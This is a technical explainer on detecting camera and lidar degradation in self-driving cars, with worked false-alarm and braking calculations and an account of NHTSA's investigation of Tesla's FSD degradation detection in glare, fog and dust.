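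Yatbaz and colleagues built a monitor for a lidar detector. At each step it summarises the activity inside the detector's network with five statistics per channel, such as the mean and the maximum, and a small network uses these statistics from several steps to detect signs of failure. A frame counts as a failure if the detector missed, or misplaced by more than 3 metres, any road user up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side.

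Yatbaz and colleagues' best monitor scored 0.686 with one frame and 0.704 with four frames covering 1.5 seconds, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. To catch 80% of the failures, it had to raise false alarms on 50.2% of the good frames, and catching 95% increased that rate to 75.9%. The researchers conclude that the monitor should support other evidence rather than trigger alarms alone.

One version predicted failures 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as present ones (0.687 against 0.692). According to the paper, persistent errors could contribute to this. If runs of misses last that long, a monitor that detects the present miss has also predicted the later one, so predicting ahead may not be much harder.

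In principle, a learned monitor can detect both glare and partial occlusion, because it can learn whatever patterns accompany missed objects. Neither experiment tested a low sun or measured occlusion separately, so we don't know how well such a monitor would work in the scene with the van.

### Disagreement between sensors

When lidar detects a pedestrian and the camera doesn't, at least one of them is wrong. Kang and colleagues projected the boxes from a lidar detector onto the camera image and counted those that no camera box overlapped. They tested this on vehicles in the nuScenes recordings, and 49 of the 50 alarms they checked involved a real error.

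Comparing the two sensors raises no alarm if both miss the same person. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes and found that 13.7% of the pedestrians and 5.3% of the cars were detected only by the camera. If glare had blinded the camera, both sensors would have missed these pedestrians.

A lack of lidar points doesn't prove that the road is empty either. *AutoAgent0* (2026), an experimental driving system, therefore doesn't treat invalid lidar data as evidence that an object is absent. It looks for detected objects with too little lidar support and for clusters of lidar points that don't match any detected object.

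A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one has failed, but a third sensor can help. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, run many such comparisons and look for the smallest set of faults that explains the results. If lidar and radar agree with each other but not with the camera, a single camera fault explains the disagreement. They report that in simulations with Baidu's Apollo software, their monitors detected failures early enough to stop the car before a crash. The smallest explanation can still be wrong, for example when a parked car hides a child from a low-mounted lidar and radar but not from a camera behind the windscreen. The method would then identify the camera as faulty, although it was the only sensor that detected the child.

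A detailed map can serve as another reference. If it places a traffic light straight ahead and the detector doesn't find one, the camera may be blinded in that direction. This check could reveal glare before any pedestrian appears, but the map doesn't include the pedestrian or the parked van.

Comparing sensors is probably the best of these checks against glare, because sunlight barely affects radar and affects lidar only somewhat. It helps much less with occlusion, because a lidar mounted near the camera has nearly the same line of sight, so the van hides the same half of the pedestrian from both.

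### How many alarms are true

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if the state it detects is rare. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 90% of degraded frames and 1% of all others. An hour of driving at ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames. If 0.1% of them are degraded, the monitor detects about 32 of those 36 frames. It also raises about 360 false alarms in the other 35,964, so only 8% of its alarms are true.

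In general, with p as the share of degraded frames:

share of true alarms = hit rate × p ÷ (hit rate × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%. The table also applies the formula to the lidar monitor, for which failures were far more common:

| Monitor | Share of frames with a problem | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are true |
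|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, all driving | 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| Invented, facing a low sun | 10% | 90% | 1% | 91% |
| Yatbaz and colleagues | 15.25% | 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| Yatbaz and colleagues | 15.25% | 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

Picking frames at random would have found a failure 15% of the time, so the lidar monitor's alarms carry some information, but not much.

The second row shows how a car could judge its alarms better using data it already has. It can tell from its clock, position and heading when it is facing a low sun, and an alarm at such a time is much more credible than the same alarm at noon. Similarly, a row of parked cars could make an occlusion alarm more credible.

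### What waiting for confirmation costs

A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait until several frames in a row agree. This helps less when false alarms repeat across frames, and they often do, because a sunlit white wall that triggers the monitor in one frame will probably trigger it in the next. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, requiring five in a row would cut a 1% rate to one in ten billion. Requiring five also makes the monitor miss more degraded states. With a hit rate of 90% and independent frames, it would flag all of the first five degraded frames only 59% of the time.

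Confirmation also uses up distance. Suppose glare hides the pedestrian for two seconds, starting when the car is 40 metres away at 50 km/h. After the alarm, the car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows at a gentle 2 m/s² until the detector finds the pedestrian. The table shows how hard it must brake from then on, with another 0.3 seconds of reaction time at constant speed:

| Frames needed for an alarm | Speed when the detector finds the pedestrian | Required deceleration |
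|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 km/h | 4.9 m/s² |
| 3 | 40 km/h | 5.7 m/s² |
| 5 | 41 km/h | 6.5 m/s² |
| 10 | 45 km/h | 8.7 m/s² |
| 15 | 49 km/h | 11.1 m/s² |
| No alarm | 50 km/h | 12.0 m/s² |

If the car can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road, it avoids the collision when the monitor raises the alarm after five frames, but not after ten. On a wet road, where braking is limited to 5 m/s², it avoids the collision only if the alarm is immediate.

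A monitor can use several seconds of past frames and still produce a result at every frame, so using them doesn't necessarily cause a delay. But the gain may be modest. For one version of the lidar monitor set to catch 95% of failures, extending the input from one frame to 3.5 seconds cut the false-alarm rate from 82.6% to 77.4%.

Checking only some frames also adds delay. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest running the monitor every few frames because a second large network takes significant extra computing. If it checks every fifth frame, glare could last almost half a second before the monitor receives an affected image.

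### When monitor and detector fail together

The argument for independence goes like this:

1. A monitor adds safety only if it raises an alarm when the detector misses something that matters.
2. If the condition that blinds the detector also silences the monitor, there is no alarm.
3. A monitor that uses the same camera receives the same damaged image.
4. It will therefore tend to be silent when the car most needs it.

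The third step is true, but the fourth doesn't always follow. Saturation is excellent evidence that part of the image is useless, and a monitor can measure it without finding the pedestrian. Sharing the camera is a serious weakness only if the monitor needs the information that the glare has destroyed.

The monitor of Zimmermann and colleagues feeds the same image to two different networks and compares their summaries of it. They expect the summaries to diverge whenever the image contains something unfamiliar to either network, which would trigger an alarm. Accepting only the images that passed the monitor cut the miss rate by 57% on ordinary photographs, but by only 16% in rain, snow and fog. A low sun might give a different result, but the comparison suggests that adding a second network does not replace adding a second source of information.

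The problem is subtler in *AutoAgent0*, where a model that interprets images and text can review a case after lidar and camera have disagreed in enough frames. The model receives the camera image, with the object's position marked, and a close-up of the same area. If glare has washed out that area, the lidar may be right about a pedestrian, but the model's only evidence is a description of the disagreement and a white patch.

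A high average hit rate can also hide cases where the detector and the monitor fail together. Suppose glare causes half of the dangerous misses and occlusion causes the other half. An image check catches 95% of the glare misses but only 1% of the occlusion misses, and those by accident. It would then fail to catch 52 out of 100 dangerous misses, while a company that had tested it only on glare would expect 5. Before relying on a monitor, engineers therefore need to know its hit rate on the detector's actual misses, separately for each cause.

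### What a driverless car can do after an alarm

A driver-assistance car can send the alarm to the driver, as Tesla's degradation detection does. A driverless car has to respond by itself. Zimmermann and colleagues mention asking a human operator as one option, but an operator watching the car's video sees the same washed-out picture, and the car may have only a second or two to respond.

Slowing down is usually the best first response because a false alarm then delays the car only slightly. Driving 100 metres at 40 instead of 50 km/h takes 1.8 seconds longer. If a false alarm lasts a single frame and the car slows at 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second, it loses less than 0.4 km/h. The car can therefore ease off at the first alarm, without waiting for confirmation, and brake harder if the alarm persists. If the detector is still reliable up to 10 metres, the car can stop within that distance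 from 38 km/h on a dry road and 31 km/h on a wet one, given the same reaction time and braking limits as before.

To pass the van at a greater distance, the planner needs a monitor that reports where the problem is. Glare segmentation does this, but the lidar monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues reports only that something has probably been missed somewhere ahead. That gives the planner a reason to slow down, but not to move left or right.

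A car still waiting to turn can easily call off the turn, so the planner can respond to weaker alarms there than on the open road. Waiting won't remove the glare, because the sun moves only a quarter of a degree a minute, so the car may have to take another route by going straight or turning right. The planner should also check before the turn whether the front camera will face the sun halfway through.

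The last resort is a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car stops in the safest place it can reach. Braking gently from 50 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes about 7 seconds and 48 metres, so brief glare may end before the car stops. Stopping in the lane is risky when the drivers behind are facing the same low sun. Pulling over is often better, but the car must then detect what is beside it, and the Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over.

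A car that stops while facing the sun may also be unable to move off again, because its camera images will be just as poor a minute later. A sun 5 degrees above the horizon takes at least 20 minutes to set. If the car has radar or lidar, it can creep forward to a shaded spot or around a corner. A car that relies only on cameras would do better to stop before it loses its view, which again requires an early alarm.

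## Warning the driver in time: the US investigation of Tesla

A driver-assistance system can respond to poor camera visibility by alerting the driver to take over. This protects a pedestrian only if the system's monitor detects the poor visibility, the alert comes early enough, and the driver can see the danger and brake. Since October 2024, the US regulator NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) meets these conditions in glare, fog and dust.

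Tesla and NHTSA call the monitor "degradation detection". It is meant to recognise when the cameras no longer show enough for the current driving task and alert the driver. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed the monitor in mid-2021, when it began phasing out radar. If the detector and the monitor both fail, the driver is the only backup.

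### From a fatal crash to an engineering analysis

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla Model Y with FSD switched on struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* (Chen, 2026) reports that the victim was directing traffic after an earlier collision linked to sun glare. Glare had therefore probably already affected at least one human driver at the same place. Tesla settled the lawsuit over the death in June 2026, which Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes as a quiet resolution. Because of the settlement, no court has ruled on the cause.

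Car makers must report certain crashes involving driver assistance under NHTSA's Standing General Order. Tesla reported this one almost seven months after it happened and began to develop an update to degradation detection the next day. The main events since then are:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the fatal crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts work on an update to degradation detection |
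| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, PE24031 |
| 5 November 2024 | NHTSA sends its first information request |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002 |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends a new request with 24 parts |
| 12 August and 23 September 2026 | Tesla's answers are due |

An engineering analysis is the second, more detailed stage of a defect investigation. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes it as the last investigative step. NHTSA can then close the case or seek a recall. It has not found a defect, and its documents still refer to an "alleged defect". NHTSA can close a long inquiry because it no longer sees a significant risk, as it did with its earlier investigation of phantom braking in Teslas.

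The upgrade also raised the number of vehicles under investigation from 2,410,002 to an estimated 3,203,754. The newer figure comes from NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that opened the engineering analysis. It covers cars through model year 2026, while the earlier figure stops at 2024, so most of the increase probably comes from newer cars.

NHTSA has also redefined the alleged defect. In its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the alleged defect was a failure to fully detect reduced visibility or respond to it appropriately. It is now a failure of degradation detection to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Suppose the car drives into glare, warns the driver ten seconds before it reaches a pedestrian, and then fails to brake. That could count as a defect under the first definition but perhaps not under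 the second, because the driver had time to act. The newer definition makes the alert central to the case and fits Tesla's description of FSD as a system that needs a driver.

### Nine crashes and several other counts

News reports give different numbers of crashes because NHTSA's documents contain several counts, each covering something different. The investigation began with four reports, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). By March 2026 the agency counted nine crashes: seven from reports under the Standing General Order or the media, two from Tesla, and none from owners' complaints to the agency.

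In the engineering analysis, NHTSA will also examine six more recent incidents that it calls "potentially related". It has asked Tesla for data on larger groups of incidents. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) refers to 22 incidents, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) refers to another eight. These 30 can't be added to the six, because some incidents may be in both counts and a request for data doesn't show that poor visibility played a role.

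The injury figures are confusing too. The 2024 summary lists one injury incident and one fatal incident. Both 2026 summaries list two injury incidents but only one injury, along with the same death. NHTSA doesn't explain the change. The newer tables most likely count the fatal crash as an injury incident as well, in which case the five added crashes involved no reported injuries.

The nine crashes can't be sorted reliably by whether glare, fog or dust reduced visibility, and only the fatal one has a reported link to glare. NHTSA writes only that the poor visibility arose from conditions "such as" these. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the cars in the first four crashes as one Model Y and three Model 3s, but doesn't say which conditions each car crashed in.

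This matters because the three conditions call for different remedies. Better image processing may help against glare, but not against a dust cloud that completely hides a stopped vehicle. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones from both the camera and the driver, so driving more slowly helps both. If most of the nine crashes happened in fog or dust, a fix for glare would have prevented few of them. Radar could have provided some information in all three conditions.

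NHTSA believes these crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing them uniformly. Separately, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit of numerous Tesla reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes. Late reports can delay an investigation that uses them to find its cases.

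### Whether the system recognises poor visibility

NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. In some additional crashes identified through Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These are probably among the five crashes added to the original four, though NHTSA doesn't specify which ones.

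A vehicle directly ahead is usually large and near the middle of the image. If FSD missed one and gave the driver no timely alert, the detector and the monitor failed together. Whether FSD lost the vehicle or never detected it matters for a remedy, because a monitor can react when a track vanishes but not when there was never a track.

The findings don't show how often degradation detection works. When it alerts the driver in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to investigate. NHTSA also counts only crashes in which FSD was engaged at some point from 15 seconds before the crash until the end of the crash. A crash would not count if the driver had taken over immediately after an alert 20 seconds before it. Late alerts are therefore bound to be common among the crashes counted. The data also omit failures in which the driver notices the danger without an alert and brakes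 in time to avoid a crash.

Nine crashes among millions of cars could reflect a rare failure or a common one that drivers usually correct. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. With that data, it could calculate crashes per mile with FSD, but not crashes per mile in low sun, which would be more useful.

Tesla estimates that its update to degradation detection may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. That doesn't mean the update would have prevented them. Jalopnik calls three out of nine a failing grade, which is fair if Tesla meant the update to deal with all nine. An earlier alert in a third of the crashes would still be an improvement. But the update apparently leaves the other six unexplained, and NHTSA writes that it is concerned about the system both as first deployed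 and after the update. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

#### The "Vision Failsafe" error counts

In its July letter, NHTSA asks about two pieces of software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It doesn't explain how they work, but they appear to be older and newer parts of degradation detection. For each, NHTSA wants to know how many degraded cases it detected and missed, how many non-degraded cases did and did not trigger an alarm, and the threshold for an alarm. The agency can calculate the hit rate and the false-alarm rate from these counts.

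NHTSA also asks how many training and test examples show fog, glare or dust. Without that breakdown, a good overall hit rate doesn't rule out that the monitor catches fog but hardly any glare.

NHTSA also asks about every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary slowing in poor visibility, and whether these changes led to more missed detections. If Tesla reduced phantom braking by raising the threshold for an alarm, the same change could have made degradation detection slower to react to glare.

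#### Photon counting and "Radar Saves Us"

NHTSA asks Tesla for the tests behind its claim that photon counting, which uses raw camera values, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. It also asks which software and hardware versions have the feature, whether each car that crashed had it, and whether it would have helped.

The agency also wants to know whether Tesla changed the thresholds of its failsafes because of photon counting. Fewer alarms would be reasonable if the network can now find objects in images where it used to miss them. But if Tesla overestimated the benefit, the change would remove alarms in the cases where the pixels have saturated and the raw values don't help.

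In the letter's best-known request, NHTSA asks for the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had submitted in answer to the first information request. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to the changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

The document's contents are not public, so its title is weak evidence. The document might describe crashes that radar prevented, or it might make an argument for radar that Tesla's engineers then tested and rejected. The July letter does not include the document's author or date. The test records would be better evidence, especially if they compare the same drives with and without radar.

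NHTSA also asks for the greatest distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Investigators could calculate safe speeds directly from these distances. For example, if FSD detected a pedestrian in glare only at 30 metres, it could stop by itself from about 70 km/h on a dry road and 57 km/h on a wet one.

### How early the alert has to come

In its July letter, NHTSA asks how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches itself off. NHTSA also asks how long FSD takes to determine whether to stay on, and whether the car brakes, slows or steers before or as FSD disengages.

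All these stages have to finish early enough to leave the driver time to react. In the scene with the van, the car is 40 metres from the pedestrian on a dry road, which leaves 2.0 seconds to recognise the glare, issue the alert and get the driver's foot onto the brake. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds, the software has half a second, or five frames. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds, even an instant alert comes too late, and the car hits the pedestrian at 37 km/h.

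The table shows how far from an obstacle the alert must come for the driver to stop on a dry road:

| Time from alert to braking | At 50 km/h | At 80 km/h | At 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 33 m | 64 m | 104 m |
| 2.5 s | 47 m | 86 m | 135 m |
| 5 s | 82 m | 142 m | 211 m |

An alert "immediately before the crash" comes too late at any speed. If it comes one second before impact, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to start braking will not have started when the car hits.

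The car can warn the driver about glare before a pedestrian is close. The sun is often in the image for many seconds before anybody appears, and the car can predict the glare even earlier. A bend, the crest of a hill or a turn at a junction can bring the sun into view suddenly, but a map would show these in advance. Fog and dust are harder to predict, though the camera may see the edge of a fog bank or dust cloud before the car enters it. In its request, NHTSA measures time from when the obscured area first comes into view, so the answers should show whether FSD uses this time to warn the driver.

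Giving drivers an early alert is easier than getting them to take it seriously. A car that warns its driver every time it faces the sun will mostly do so when there is no danger, and drivers may soon ignore the alerts.

The driver's response time matters less if the car slows down while it alerts the driver. Suppose FSD alerts the driver 40 metres from a pedestrian and, 0.3 seconds later, begins to slow gently at 2 m/s². A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to brake then needs to brake at only 4.4 m/s² to stop in time. If the car had not slowed, the same driver would have hit the pedestrian at 37 km/h.

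#### A yellow alert without a chime

In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and how the change has affected drivers' ability to recognise that they need to step in. It also asks which alerts drivers can swipe away or turn off.

There is a reasonable case for the change, because red with a chime suggests an emergency, and a car whose view is somewhat worse than usual may still be driving well. If drivers often get such alerts and usually no danger follows, they may learn to ignore them, even when they need to take over. Keeping red for "take over now" would make that signal stand out.

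But a silent alert works only if the driver looks at the screen. Drivers may miss it because they are carefully watching the road through the glare, or because they are looking at a phone. A dim screen is also harder to see when the eyes have adapted to a bright sky. The driver can hear a chime in all these cases, so removing it takes away the part of the alert that sunlight can't affect. Tesla could have kept the yellow colour and used a softer sound. Whether the change contributed to any of the nine crashes depends on which version each car had, and NHTSA has also asked for that information.

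### The driver in the same sun

An attentive driver can see a low sun without an alert, but can't see how glare affects the network's detections. The best argument for leaving glare to the driver is that, unlike a software error, it is in plain view. However, the car may have driven into the sun without trouble on every previous trip, and it behaves exactly the same way in the seconds before it misses a pedestrian. The driver would have to notice that the car isn't slowing when it should.

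American road designers commonly allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to notice a hazard and start braking, although many drivers react faster. Experiments on handovers, mostly in driving simulators, generally find that people respond to an urgent takeover request in about two to three seconds, though times vary widely. People tend to respond faster to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual signal, and more slowly if they have been using a phone. These results are evidence against removing the chime.

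Many of the people in these experiments were allowed to look away from the road, so an attentive FSD driver might do better. But the experiments usually gave them a clear request to take over, while in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, that request came at the last moment or not at all. Simulator screens are also far dimmer than the sun, so the usual takeover times don't include the effect of being dazzled.

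#### Stray light in the eye

The eye scatters light much as a camera lens does. Vision researchers estimate the resulting veil with the Stiles–Holladay formula:

L = 10 × E ÷ θ²

Here L is the brightness of the veil in candelas per square metre, E is the light, in lux, that reaches the eye from the glare source, and θ is the angle, in degrees, between the source and the point the driver is looking at.

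A sun 5 degrees above the horizon might deliver 20,000 lux. If the pedestrian stands directly below it, the veil is 10 × 20,000 ÷ 25 = 8,000 candelas per square metre. If the pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 100 and the shaded wall behind it 200, the veil raises these to 8,100 and 8,200, so the wall is only 1.2% brighter than the coat. People can barely see a 1% difference in a large, sharp shape under ideal conditions, so a driver glancing along a street could easily miss this one.

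At 10 degrees from the sun, the veil is a quarter as strong and the difference rises to nearly 5%. In a common extension of the formula that accounts for age, the veil is about twice as strong for a 70-year-old as for a young adult.

But with the sun 5 degrees up, the driver's visor can block it without covering the pedestrian, which removes most of the glare scattered inside the eye. A dirty windscreen still scatters light towards the driver, because it is in front of the visor. The driver can also use clues that a detector may not have learned, such as other cars stopping for no visible reason. The van, however, hides almost the same half of the pedestrian from the driver as from the camera.

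Driver supervision is therefore least reliable in the conditions where the software fails most often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in good light the software misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the driver fails to step in one time in 100. In glare, suppose those rates rise to one in 10 and one in 5. If the two failures are independent in each condition, they occur together once in 100,000 encounters in good light and once in 50 in glare. The joint failure rate is 2,000 times higher in glare, although the software's own miss rate is only 100 times higher.

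#### What drivers believe about their role

The driver also has to be watching. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes automation complacency, the tendency of drivers to become less vigilant when a system handles routine driving smoothly. It reports that on 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on, and the crash happened at night, so it provides no evidence about glare. If the driver's account is accurate, it shows that a driver can be asleep while using FSD, even though the system requires supervision.

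In the July 2026 letter, NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It doesn't give the evidence for this in each crash. It asks Tesla which hand positions and activities are acceptable while FSD is on, how these affect a driver's ability to intervene, and what data Tesla has on reaction times.

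Tesla has consistently told NHTSA that the driver is in charge. At a briefing in April 2024, according to an email attached to the first information request, it pointed to its owner's manual, its display and a YouTube video, all of which tell drivers to stay vigilant and in full control. The video had 212,500 views. In the same email, an NHTSA official complained that Tesla was spreading a different message on social media. One post the official objected to showed a driver with his hands off the wheel. It had 50.3 million views, more than 200 times as many as the video, though some of the people who saw it will never use FSD.

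The July letter lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. One is Elon Musk's reply to a post that said FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. He wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Both statements could be true in the narrow sense that FSD stays switched on. But a driver who takes them to mean that FSD sees well enough has less reason to take over when a low sun comes into view.

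### Tesla's position and the missing answers

Tesla's defense has some merit. It sells FSD as driver assistance, and every crash under investigation involved a driver who was supposed to be watching the road. It started work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash, and it has since announced a technique for dealing with glare. Some of the nine crashes involved software Tesla has since replaced, so they may not reflect how its current cars behave.

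The weak point is that outsiders can check little of the evidence. When Tesla answered the first information request, it asked for permanent confidentiality for everything it had marked. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that competitors could use the material to improve their own vehicles and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear its brand. Tesla also requested confidentiality for the whole of a later reply, which has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate reason to withhold material that describes how the software works, but a less convincing reason to withhold the number of degraded images that the monitor missed, since that number would do little to help a competitor build a better monitor.

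Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, the company asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended their deadline to 23 September. These eight include the requests on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the list of driver alerts. The August deadline still applied to the questions on the time to an alert, the detection distances, the change from red to yellow, the failsafe error counts and drivers' reaction times.

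Both deadlines have passed, but NHTSA doesn't appear to have published any answers or announced a decision. Tesla may have replied but again requested confidentiality. An incomplete or late answer can bring a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

If NHTSA finds a defect, the remedy could be another software update. Tesla could restore the chime, alert the driver earlier, or make the car slow down whenever sun glare keeps it from seeing ahead. A software update can't add radar to cars built without it, so any remedy for those cars short of new hardware has to rely on what the cameras and the driver can still see.
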